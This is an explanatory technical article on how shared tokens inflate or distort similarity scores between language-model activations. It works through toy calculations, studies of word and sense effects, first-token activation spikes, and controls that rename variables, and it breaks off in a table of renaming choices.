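# Surface-Token Leakage in Representation Similarity Experiments

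## What similarity experiments measure and how shared tokens enter

A representation similarity experiment compares a language model's internal vectors for different inputs. Researchers use it to test whether the model treats two inputs as cases of the same thing, such as a concept, a grammatical structure or a kind of situation. If the vectors for "the doctor treated the patient" and "a physician looked after the sick man" are close together, researchers take this as evidence that the model represents the meaning the sentences share.

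Inputs that share a meaning often also share words, names or formatting, which raise the similarity score whether or not the model represents the meaning. Surface-token leakage is the part of a similarity score, or of a classifier's accuracy, that comes from shared wording but that the researcher attributes to a shared concept. It results from how transformers, the networks behind most current language models, process text.

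### How a word passes through a transformer

Before a transformer processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers can count shared tokens to measure exactly how much wording two inputs have in common. The model looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for each vocabulary item. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so researchers compare embeddings to see how similar two tokens are before context affects their representations.

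The vectors next pass through a stack of layers, and comparing layers shows at what depth a property appears. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from one token position to another, and its MLP, a small network whose units are the neurons, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. They use this sum to trace what one part of a model passes to another. With e for the embedding, a for what attention adds and m for what the MLP adds, the stream after L layers is

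h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position, usually taken from the residual stream. All the scores below are computed from activations.

The word "bank" has the same embedding in "she sat on the river bank" and "she paid the cheque in at the bank". Attention heads can then add information from "river" at the position of "bank" in the first sentence, and from "cheque" in the second. By the last layer, the two activations differ in what the layers added about the context, but they still share the embedding and whatever the layers added in response to the word alone.

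Elhage and colleagues note that information added to the residual stream persists unless another layer deletes it. They also found that embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves later layers room to write elsewhere. Some deletion probably happens, since they saw hints of neurons and heads that read a dimension and write back its negative. *TIDE* (2026) criticizes standard transformers for supplying token identity only once, at the input, and proposes feeding it into every layer.

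A word can evidently stay readable from the activation at its position even when most of that activation comes from other tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, trained a linear map from the activations of BERT, an early language model, back to the input embeddings, then looked up the nearest token in the same sequence. This recovered 93% of tokens even at the last layer. The lookup chose among only the tokens in that sequence, 58 on average, which is much easier than picking a word out of the whole vocabulary. They also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to an activation. The median contribution of a token to the activation at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last.

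Word identity also persists in newer models, though more of it is lost with depth. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers on activations from 25 models to recover a word's dictionary form. Accuracy in English began between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth, while grammatical features such as tense and number stayed readable throughout. In the middle layers, the dictionary form was far easier to recover from the residual stream (about 0.6 to 0.9) than from the outputs of attention heads (about 0.2 to 0.4), as one would expect if the word survives mostly because nothing has overwritten it. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, instead found token identity least readable around mid-depth, with a partial recovery afterwards.

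The training objective matters too. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) found that occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" became mixed in the layers of translation models and ordinary language models, but became separated in a model trained to fill in masked words.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard decoder-only (left-to-right) transformer, two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components and random initial weights, and it shows that gradient descent preserves the property. The paper's algorithm reconstructs the exact text from one layer's activations at all positions. But the theorem does not establish how much the activations differ or in which directions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty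 Middle* (2026) identifies the geometry of this recoverable signal as the open question, and similarity scores depend on that geometry.

### The scores

A ten-token text yields ten activations per layer. To get one vector per text, a researcher either averages them (mean pooling) or takes the last one. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Researchers use it to rank pairs of inputs by how similarly a model represents them. A similarity matrix lists these scores for every pair in a set of inputs and shows which inputs form groups.

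Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, correlates one similarity matrix with another, or with a table of which inputs ought to be alike. Because it compares patterns of similarity across pairs of inputs, it works for two systems with different numbers of units. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes its use for comparing brain activity with computational models, and one species with another.

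Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a normalized score of agreement between two similarity matrices. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations or rescaling them uniformly does not change the score, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) used CKA to find corresponding representations in networks trained from different random initializations.

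Researchers often use RSA and CKA to compare two models on the same inputs, and shared wording affects these comparisons too. Two texts with many words in common may have similar representations in both models for that reason alone, which makes the models seem similar. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies the similarity structure of the inputs as a confounder of both scores. A separate approach, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) calls functional similarity, compares outputs instead of activations.

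Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether a property of the input can be predicted from a model's activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) warns that high accuracy can mislead, because the probe may have memorized surface patterns and the model may not use the information the probe finds.

An SAE feature is one coordinate of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the numbers, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers use the features to name what a model is processing and to steer its behavior. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for "sycophantic praise" in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. If the texts that activate a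 feature share a word as well as a theme, the label may name the theme when the feature is responding to the word.

### A worked example with ten tokens

Suppose each token has its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and each meaning has a unit vector perpendicular to all the token vectors. In any text, the activation at a token is the token's own vector plus s times the vector for the text's meaning, where s sets how strongly meaning shows at each position. Each text has ten different tokens, and the researcher averages their activations.

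Suppose we compare one text, the anchor, with a lexical distractor that shares eight tokens with it but has an unrelated meaning, and with a paraphrase that shares two tokens with it and has the same meaning. Rizwan and colleagues tested real models on triplets of this kind.

The averaged vector of each text contains one tenth of each token vector and s times the meaning vector, so its squared length is 10 × 0.01 + s², or 0.1 + s². Every shared token adds 0.01 to the dot product of two texts, and a shared meaning adds s². This gives

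cosine(anchor, distractor) = 0.08 / (0.1 + s²)

cosine(anchor, paraphrase) = (0.02 + s²) / (0.1 + s²)

The table also includes a small example of RSA. The distractor is assumed to contain both tokens that the paraphrase shares with the anchor, so the three pairs share eight, two and two tokens. The second-to-last column gives the correlation between the three cosines and these counts. The last column gives the correlation between the cosines and a table that assigns 1 to the pair with a common meaning and 0 to the others. Three pairs are far too few for a real analysis.

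| s | Cosine with distractor | Cosine with paraphrase | Correlation with shared tokens | Correlation with shared meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 0.245 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.77 | −0.29 | 0.97 |

At s = 0.2 the distractor scores higher than the paraphrase, and at s = 0.3 it scores lower. The order changes at s² = 0.06, or s ≈ 0.245. Below that point, meaning is present in every activation, but a researcher who looked only at the ranking would conclude that the model had missed it. Shared wording can therefore hide a concept as well as make an absent one seem present. Leakage also affects the scores above that point. At s = 0.3 the distractor still scores 0.42, all of it from tokens, and shared tokens supply nearly a fifth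 of the paraphrase's 0.58.

The crossing depends on the choice of summary vector. When activations are averaged over texts of 100 tokens with the same proportions of overlap, it falls to s of about 0.08, because averaging shrinks the contribution of the individual token vectors but leaves the meaning vector at full size. If a researcher instead uses only the last activation, and the anchor and distractor end in the same token while the paraphrase ends in another, the paraphrase scores as more similar to the anchor than the distractor does only when s exceeds 1. Real models gather context into the last position, so s should be larger there, but Rizwan and colleagues still found that averages generally separated paraphrases from distractors better than last-token activations did.

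Real activations differ from the example in at least two ways. Token embeddings are close to perpendicular, according to *Representational Capacity* (2026), but capitalized and inflected variants of a word cluster together, and related words such as "cat" and "dog" seem to point in partly similar directions. The token vectors therefore carry some meaning, so a correction that removes everything traceable to the tokens may also remove part of the concept.

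The other departure is a component that all texts share. During debugging for *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), mean pooling in left-to-right models gave cosines of about 1 for almost any pair of words, even random ones, because a single early token had an enormous activation and dominated the average. The fix was to exclude the first position. In the ten-token example at s = 0.2, adding a common perpendicular vector of length 1 to every average has the same effect on a smaller scale, raising cosines of 0.57 and 0.43 to 0.95 and 0.93. The distractor still has the higher cosine, but both texts now look nearly identical to the anchor.

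### When token information is a confound

A confound is a factor other than the hypothesized cause that produces the expected result. Token information is a confound only when the claim is about something other than tokens. Brunner and colleagues, and Li and Subramani, studied whether a model's activations retain the identity of the input word, so recovering the word is their finding. Token information becomes a confound when someone cites similar activations for two sentences about banks as evidence that the model has a concept of finance, because words shared by the sentences could also produce the similarity.

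Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, study neurons that respond to "bank" in both its senses. Standard measures count such a neuron as evidence of superposition, the packing of several unrelated concepts into the same units. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that many of these neurons respond to the word form. They accept that the neurons may be useful before the model disambiguates the word, and object only to counting them as compressed concepts.

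Whether an experiment suffers from leakage therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. That two prompts produce similar activations is a measurement, but the claim that the model recognizes the same kind of dilemma in both needs evidence that the similarity would remain if the wording changed.

Machine-learning researchers more often use "leakage" for test data that has found its way into training, a fault that fresh test data fixes. Brunner and colleagues kept all tokens of a sentence on the same side of the split between training and test data, which prevents a classifier from being tested on sentences it has already seen. A clean split does not prevent surface-token leakage. If every example of a property contains the same telltale word, that word will appear in the test sentences too. Preventing this requires data in which wording and meaning vary independently. Privacy researchers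 also use "leakage" for activations that reveal a user's text to an outsider. Token identity is readable from the activations in both cases, but the privacy concern is that someone can recover the text at all.

### Other names for the problem

The literature has no settled name for surface-token leakage, and the terms in use differ somewhat in meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa use "lexical confound" for overlap in neuron activity that comes from a shared word form. Rizwan and colleagues define "lexical influence" as a particular failure, in which a model places the anchor closer to the distractor than to the paraphrase. By that definition, the ten-token example shows lexical influence at s = 0.2 but not at s = 0.3, although shared tokens contribute to both cosines in each case. A test that counts only such failures will miss leakage that inflates scores without changing their order.

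"Surface cue" is a broader term for any feature of a text's form that a model or probe can use instead of its meaning. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026), a paper on questionnaire items, uses "lexical and template confounding", which also covers stock phrasing repeated from item to item. Papers tend to use "format sensitivity" when the shared material is layout, punctuation or the arrangement of a prompt. That term often describes changes in a model's answers, which can be observed without measuring its activations.

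## Measuring how much similarity comes from shared words

Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of shared wording on similarity scores in real models. Ait Hou and Hwa compared occurrences of single words and estimated how much a shared word and a shared meaning each add to the score. Rizwan and colleagues compared whole sentences and counted how often a sentence was closer to one with similar wording than to one with the same meaning. Both results depend on which activations the researchers compared, and some activations give high similarity for any pair of texts.

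### Crossing word and sense

In ordinary text, two occurrences of a word usually have the same meaning, so either the word or the meaning could make their activations similar. A researcher can use words with several senses and sets of synonyms to vary one while holding the other fixed. Ait Hou and Hwa's procedure has five steps.

1. Choose words with two clearly different senses. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the sense of each word. Every word had at least five sentences for each of its two senses. They dropped 31 common verbs such as "have" and "get", whose listed senses differ mostly in grammar.
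2. Form four kinds of sentence pair. The target words may share both word and sense (two banks that lend money), only the word (a bank that lends money and a river bank), only the sense (two synonyms), or neither.
3. Run the model on each sentence and record its MLP neurons at the target word. If the tokenizer splits the word, use the last piece.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair and average it within each kind. There were about 12,500 pairs of synonyms and about 40,700 of each other kind, because only 251 of the words had a synonym with enough sentences.
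5. Combine the four averages into the lexical contribution ratio,

R_lex = (C_word − C_sense) / (C_both − C_neither)

C_word is the average cosine for pairs that share only the word, C_sense for pairs that share only the sense, and so on. The numerator is positive when a shared word raises similarity more than a shared sense does. The denominator is the difference in average cosine between the most and least similar kinds of pair.

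In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs that shared only the word were more similar than pairs that shared only the sense. The order was the same when Ait Hou and Hwa counted the neurons active in both sentences instead of computing cosines. In GPT-2, R_lex fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, but stayed between 0.42 and 0.46 from the fifth layer to the tenth. In LLaMA-2-70B, the cosines averaged over all 80 layers were 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same sense, with an R_lex of 0.45.

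### What the ratio means

R_lex looks like the fraction of similarity that comes from the word, but it is not. Suppose that unrelated pairs have a baseline cosine B, that a shared word adds L, that a shared sense adds S, and that the two effects simply add. Then

C_neither = B, C_word = B + L, C_sense = B + S, C_both = B + L + S

and substituting these into the ratio gives

R_lex = (L − S) / (L + S)

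An R_lex of 0 therefore means that word and sense contribute equally, 1 means that only the word contributes, and a negative value means that the sense contributes more. The word's share of the combined effect is L / (L + S), which equals (1 + R_lex) / 2. LLaMA-2-70B has an R_lex of 0.45, so the word's share is about 72%. In GPT-2 the share falls from about 87% in the first layer to about 64% in the last, where the word still adds nearly twice as much similarity as the sense.

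The same equations give approximate values for the individual effects. In LLaMA-2-70B, L − S is 0.117 − 0.076 = 0.041, and dividing by 0.45 gives L + S ≈ 0.091. The shared word therefore adds about 0.066 and the shared sense about 0.025 to a baseline of about 0.051. These figures treat layer averages as single-layer values, but they show how small the meaning effect is. A researcher who found a cosine of 0.117 between two sentences would need to know the typical cosine for unrelated pairs, and whether the sentences share the target word, before attributing it to meaning.

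The calculation requires that the two effects add. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this by estimating the interaction, which is any extra similarity in pairs that share both word and sense beyond the sum of the separate effects. It was smaller than 0.04 in every model, and they concluded that the effects do add. The test is weak for a model with a narrow range of cosines. In LLaMA-2-70B, where L + S is about 0.09, an interaction close to 0.04 would be more than two fifths of the range, so the 72% is rough.

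Imperfect synonyms are a further problem, because a pair that only nearly shares a sense understates S and raises R_lex. Ait Hou and Hwa also computed a version that needs no synonyms and covers all 407 words:

(C_word − C_neither) / (C_both − C_neither)

If the effects add, this equals L / (L + S), which is the word's share itself. It changed across layers in the same way as R_lex. Shared surrounding words cause an error in the opposite direction. Two sentences about lending banks are likely to share words such as "loan", and attention can carry information from those words to the position of "bank". S would then include some surface-token leakage.

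The ratio also depends on the choice of words. Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the experiment with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences, partly because SemCor draws on texts from the 1960s. In GPT-2, R_lex fell from 0.98 to 0.57 in the last layer. That last-layer value is nearly twice the SemCor one, though they describe the two results as a close match. Using only nouns may explain part of the difference. In SemCor, nouns showed stronger word effects than verbs, and verbs made up 69% of the words with synonyms. The finding that a shared word raises similarity more than a shared sense is therefore better supported than any particular value of the ratio.

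### Comparison with the embeddings

The word effect could be left over from the embeddings, or later layers could strengthen it. To tell which, Ait Hou and Hwa computed the same ratio from the embeddings alone. They reason that if the ratio is higher in the MLP neurons than in the embeddings, the effect is not simply inherited, and they conclude that it is higher in the models.

| Model | Embeddings | First layer | Lowest layer | Last layer |
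|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The left-to-right models exceed the embedding ratio in the first layer, by about 0.03 or less except in LLaMA-2-13B. In GPT-2, the ratio falls to 0.63 by the second layer and never returns to 0.71. BERT and ELECTRA, which read text in both directions, do not exceed their embedding ratios even in the first layer. By the paper's criterion, only the first layer of some models shows evidence of amplification. The later decline is what one would expect if the word effect starts in the embeddings and context gradually dilutes it.

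Comparing the embedding ratio with the ratios at later layers is not a clean test of inheritance. Apart from differences in form such as "bank" and "banks", a word has the same embedding in all its senses, so a shared sense cannot make two occurrences of it more similar. C_word and C_both are therefore nearly equal, and the embedding ratio falls below 1 only because synonyms have somewhat similar embeddings. The effects of word and sense do not add in this case, so (1 + R_lex) / 2 no longer gives the word's share.

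Inherited and amplified word effects both raise the score, so they are equally problematic for a similarity experiment. The distinction matters more for Ait Hou and Hwa's argument about what individual neurons encode.

### Comparing a paraphrase with a distractor

The word-by-sense design needs annotated senses and compares activations at a single word. Rizwan and colleagues' test works on whole sentences. Each item consists of an anchor, a paraphrase and a distractor, as in the ten-token example. The researcher runs the model on all three, reduces each sentence to one vector per layer, scales the vectors to length 1, and measures the distance between every two of them. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so ranking by distance is equivalent to ranking by cosine. A layer succeeds on a triplet if

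dist(anchor, paraphrase) < min{dist(anchor, distractor), dist(paraphrase, distractor)}

and its success rate is the fraction of triplets for which this holds. The two sentences with the same meaning must be the closest pair of the three. If the three distances were in random order, this would happen a third of the time. A success rate well below one third therefore means that the distractor's wording is actively pulling it toward the anchor, while a rate of one third could come from vectors with no useful information at all.

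Rizwan and colleagues used two sources of triplets. CounterFact is a set of factual prompts made for research on editing what models know. They took 5,000 of its items and kept the distractors that shared the most wording with the anchor, which gave 125,000 comparisons. SugarCrepe++ has 4,752 items made from image captions. Its distractors either replace an object, attribute or relation, or swap two objects or two attributes.

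The paper's examples show that the two sets test different things. One CounterFact anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", with the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". The paraphrase shares three words with the anchor, and the distractor shares two. A model could succeed on this triplet by matching the name, so success is poor evidence that the vectors represent meaning. In SugarCrepe++, the anchor "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" has the distractor "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". The two sentences contain the same words in a different order, so averaging their context-free word embeddings could not tell them apart.

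On CounterFact, ordinary language models separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably in their later layers, but on SugarCrepe++ failures remained common even in those layers. Models with and without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, had similar success rates up to about the middle of the network. After that, the instruction-tuned models improved faster. Rizwan and colleagues infer that models come to rely on wording during pretraining and that later training only partly corrects this.

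They also tested two embedding models, which developers train to place texts with similar meanings close together. Both were nearly perfect on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++ they did best when the distractor changed the main object of the caption, and much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as color, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. Even with this training, experiments evidently still need a control for wording, particularly when the claim concerns roles or relations.

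Shared words can also inflate scores from tools that compare the activations of two texts. BERTScore, which evaluates summaries this way, gave a distractor full of the document's own words a score at least as high as the correct summary's in 64% of Rizwan and colleagues' examples. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to the text, did so in 20%.

### Choosing which activations to compare

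Ait Hou and Hwa found a positive word effect at every layer, while in Rizwan and colleagues' test the paraphrase often ranked first in the later layers. The findings are compatible because the first study used the activation at the target word and the second used a summary of the whole sentence. A word's identity should be most prominent at its own position, and one shared word is only a small part of a sentence summary.

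The choice of sentence vector also changes the result. In ordinary language models, mean pooling clearly outperformed the last token on CounterFact, though its advantage was usually smaller on SugarCrepe++. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that a single token captures too little of the sentence's meaning. The last token was also more sensitive to the instructions placed before the text. Across four prompt formats with an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model, the success curves for mean pooling were nearly identical, with an average distance correlation of 0.993 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.78 for the last token.

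Mean pooling is also flawed in left-to-right models because it includes the enormous first-position activation that pushed the cosines of random word pairs to about 1 in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces this activation to the structure of the transformer. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention heads transform it in the same way whatever text follows. The result points in a direction that one or two early layers amplify enormously. The activation then stays in the residual stream until layers near the end cancel it. When Sun and colleagues placed nearly every vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models in the first position, more than 98% produced such an activation.

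These activations contain almost nothing that distinguishes one text from another. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between them approached 1 after the amplification. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same in Qwen3-4B, which does not put a special marker at the start of a text. The first token was therefore an ordinary word that varied between inputs, but its activation hardly varied from the amplifying layer onward.

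The ten-token example shows the effect on the scores. Take s = 0.2, and give every text an additional first activation that is 100 times as long as a token vector and points in the same direction each time. The two cosines with the anchor become

cosine(anchor, distractor) = (10,000 + 8) / (10,000 + 14) = 0.9994

cosine(anchor, paraphrase) = (10,000 + 6) / (10,000 + 14) = 0.9992

Without the first activation, the distractor scored 0.57 and the paraphrase 0.43. With it, a text that shares no words or meaning with the anchor would score 0.9986. The distractor still scores higher than the paraphrase as long as the first activation is exactly the same in every text. If its direction in the distractor differed from that in the anchor by slightly more than one degree, the distractor would score lower than the paraphrase, so tiny variations at one position can determine which texts appear similar.

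Leaving the first position out of the average removes most of the problem, but may not remove all of it, because Sun and colleagues observed the same amplification at some periods and line breaks. If one set of prompts contains more line breaks than another, pooled activations could differ for that reason alone. Comparing activation lengths across all positions shows which positions to leave out.

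Unrelated texts also had high similarity scores in older models. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the average cosine between random words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in the second to eighth layers and almost 1 in the last. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average for random pairs at the same layer. If that average is 0.99, two uses of a word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair. Subtracting the same average from every score in a layer shifts the scores but doesn't change their order.

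The order can also be wrong if a few dimensions of the activations are much larger than the rest and vary from token to token. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five dimensions dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of four models. After they removed one dimension from one layer of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. The dominant dimensions correlated strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text, so they are themselves a source of surface-token leakage. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity.

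Large dimensions can also distort comparisons between models. The activation-transfer paper compared the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, excluding the first position. CKA was between 0.013 and 0.015 for the trained models and above 0.8 for untrained copies with random weights, which would mean that training had destroyed the similarity. A measure based only on whether each input has the same nearest neighbors in both models gave a more plausible result, with scores of 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained copies. The paper adopted this measure after obtaining the CKA results, and it had untrained comparisons for only one pair of models.

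These problems affect R_lex less than they affect a raw cosine. A constant component raises all four averages and narrows the differences between them by the same factor, so it cancels out of the ratio as long as the vectors have similar lengths. A component that varies with punctuation or position does not cancel.

### The dip in the middle layers

With mean pooling, the success rate in Rizwan and colleagues' test often fell around the middle of the network and then recovered. The accuracy of their linear probe for token identity was also lowest around mid-depth. They also compared the success rate with performance on MTEB, a standard set of tasks that measures how useful sentence vectors are for classification, retrieval and similar purposes. Performance on most kinds of MTEB task dipped at about the same depth, but reranking stayed roughly constant and clustering tended to improve with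 depth.

Errors caused by wording are most frequent where wording is hardest for a probe to detect. This can happen because the ranking depends on the strength of the token signal relative to the meaning signal, so the distractor can still rank higher when both weaken. A probe can also learn to use a faint signal or ignore a strong one, whereas a cosine weights every dimension by its size.

The first-position activation may account for part of the dip. Rizwan and colleagues' formula for mean pooling includes the first position, and the enormous activations occur mainly in the middle layers. Last-token vectors, which avoid the first position in any text longer than one token, mostly levelled off there instead of declining. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to suspect this activation. Researchers had observed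 that a text's activations become compressed in the middle layers, with most of their variation along a few directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one sufficiently large activation is enough to cause this compression. When they prevented it from forming in LLaMA3 8B, most of the compression disappeared. Rizwan and colleagues found their dip at the depth where compression was strongest.

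Two findings suggest that this explains only part of the dip. The token probe reads each position separately, so pooling cannot have caused its decline. One of the embedding models, whose tokens can attend in both directions, had a similar dip even though its activations were about equally compressed at every depth. Repeating the triplet test without the first position would show how much of the decline in success rates remains.

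The answer affects which layer a researcher should use. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues hold that sentence vectors perform best in the compressed middle layers, while Rizwan and colleagues found them weak there and strongest in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Until someone resolves this, a comparison at one middle layer is weak evidence about the whole model, and it is safer to compare at every layer.

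### Pairs that share no words

A simpler control is to compare only inputs that have no words in common. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* used 12 pairs of related concepts and 12 pairs of synonyms, all dissimilar in wording. It tested whether the pairs in each group were more similar than random pairs at five layers of four models, and corrected for the number of tests.

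The related concepts were significantly more similar than random pairs at every layer of Qwen2 and Mistral, but only at the first and last layers of FLAN-T5. In Phi-3 the difference narrowly missed significance at most layers. No test was significant in untrained copies of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, so the similarity depends on what the models learned. The synonyms are closer in meaning than the related concepts, but they were significantly more similar than random pairs at every layer only in Mistral. In the middle layers of the other three models they were indistinguishable from random pairs, and at one layer of Phi-3 their average cosine was 0.689, compared with 0.805 for random pairs.

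The paper concludes that in three of the four models, the similarity reflects which topics occur together in the training data more than it reflects synonymy. This control rules out shared words as an explanation but not association, since "doctor" and "hospital" appear in the same texts without meaning the same thing. The experiment also used only 12 pairs, so its failure to detect an effect of synonymy is weak evidence that there is none. Ait Hou and Hwa tested about 12,500 synonym pairs in full sentences and found that synonyms were more similar than unrelated words. The difference was small, and an experiment with 12 pairs could easily miss an effect of that size.

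### Words that share only a piece

Two inputs can have no words in common and still share tokens, because tokenizers split many words into pieces. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025), in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, tested whether shared tokens make words seem more alike, using 16,736 pairs of related words in 17 languages. French "aspirine" and "morphine", for example, both end in the token "ine". About 12% of the pairs shared a token in GPT-4o and 14% in Llama 3. English was unsuitable because its common words are mostly single tokens, and almost none of the English pairs shared a token.

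FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, provided an independent estimate of similarity. Its correlation with similarity in Llama 3's activations was 0.26 for word pairs without a shared token and 0.14 for pairs with one. For GPT-4o's ratings of how related two words are, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.05. The correlations fell mainly because pairs with dissimilar fastText vectors still received high similarity scores when they shared a token. The GPT-4o result shows that shared tokens can influence a model's answers as well as its activations.

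The Llama 3 score averages the cosines between every token of one word and every token of the other. If the words share a token, the score compares that token with itself, which raises the average unless context has changed the token's vector a great deal. FastText also uses pieces of words, so the inflation may be larger than these correlations suggest.

Researchers therefore need to count overlap in the tokens of the model under study, since letters and word parts can give a different count. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) describes two examples from earlier work by Haslett. The Chinese characters for "camel" and "tailbone" share their first token but no meaningful component, and models overrate their similarity. French "entrons" has the same verb ending, "-ons", as "portons" and "sortons", but the tokenizer puts the ending inside the longer token "rons", and models underrate the similarity.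 The word-by-sense design can have the same problem. Ait Hou and Hwa read the activation at a word's last token, so two synonyms that end in the same token would count as different words even though they share the token being read.

Excluding every pair of words that share a token would remove some real similarity of meaning along with the leakage. According to *Pseudowords as probes*, words that share a token are on average more closely related in meaning than words that share a string of letters of the same length, even when they have no meaningful part in common. "Purse" and "bursary", for instance, have a common origin.

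## Renaming variables and replacing words with nonsense words

Rewording an English sentence usually changes its meaning slightly, but renaming a variable everywhere it occurs in a program leaves the program's behavior the same. In a renaming control, a researcher changes only the names and checks whether a similarity score or a probe's accuracy drops. Ordinary language has no exact equivalent, but researchers can test claims about grammar by replacing a sentence's content words with nonsense words.

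### How to rename consistently

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose names that are safe to change. These are names that the program itself defines, such as local variables, parameters and the function's own name. The name of a library function is not safe, because the program would no longer find the function. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) also excluded names that affect how a program looks things up while running or how it interacts with other software.
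2. Replace every occurrence of the variable. A text search is not enough, because two functions may each have their own variable named "x". A parser can identify which occurrences refer to the same variable. The new name must not already be in use.
3. Check the result. Shen and colleagues compared the syntax trees of the two versions, which record the structure of the code and should be identical except for the names. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, also checked that the programs still executed correctly.
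4. Run the model on the new version and recompute the score at the same layer and the corresponding position. If the score comes from a probe, leave the probe and its decision threshold unchanged.

The following function computes an average price:

```python
def average_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    return total / len(prices)
```

With neutral names it becomes:

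```python
def func0(arg0):
    var0 = 0
    for var1 in arg0:
        var0 += var1
    return var0 / len(arg0)
```

Both versions return 4 for the list [3, 4, 5]. The name "len" stays because it belongs to Python.

There are two ways to use the new version. One is to compare a program with its own altered copy. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) does this for 14 embedding models with the formula

shift = (1 − cosine) × 100

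so a cosine of 0.95 gives a shift of 5. The shift measures how sensitive the vector is to the edit. It does not measure how much of the similarity between two different programs came from names they share. For that, the researcher compares the two programs before and after renaming one of them.

The ten-token example from the first section shows the difference. Suppose two functions of ten tokens do the same thing and share four tokens, all of them variable names. With s = 0.3, their cosine is

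(0.04 + 0.09) / (0.1 + 0.09) = 0.68

When the researcher renames the variables in only one function, the functions share no tokens and the cosine falls to 0.09 / 0.19 = 0.47. The shared names accounted for 0.21 of the original score. But if the researcher renames the variables in both functions to "var0", "var1", "var2" and "var3", the functions again share four tokens and the cosine is still 0.68. Neutral names therefore need to differ between the two functions, or the control adds back the overlap it should remove.

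### Neutral, random, shuffled and misleading names

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) reviews studies that alter programs without changing their behavior. It lists many ways of renaming, from using near-synonyms to picking words from a fixed vocabulary. Different replacement names test different things. The table shows four choices for the average-price function.

| Names | Function | List | Running total | Item | What the names test |
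|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | average_price | prices | total | price | |
| Neutral | func0 | arg0 | var0 | var1 | Whether the score needs the information in the names |
| Random | lantern | orbit | velvet | anchor | Whether unrelated words disturb the score further |
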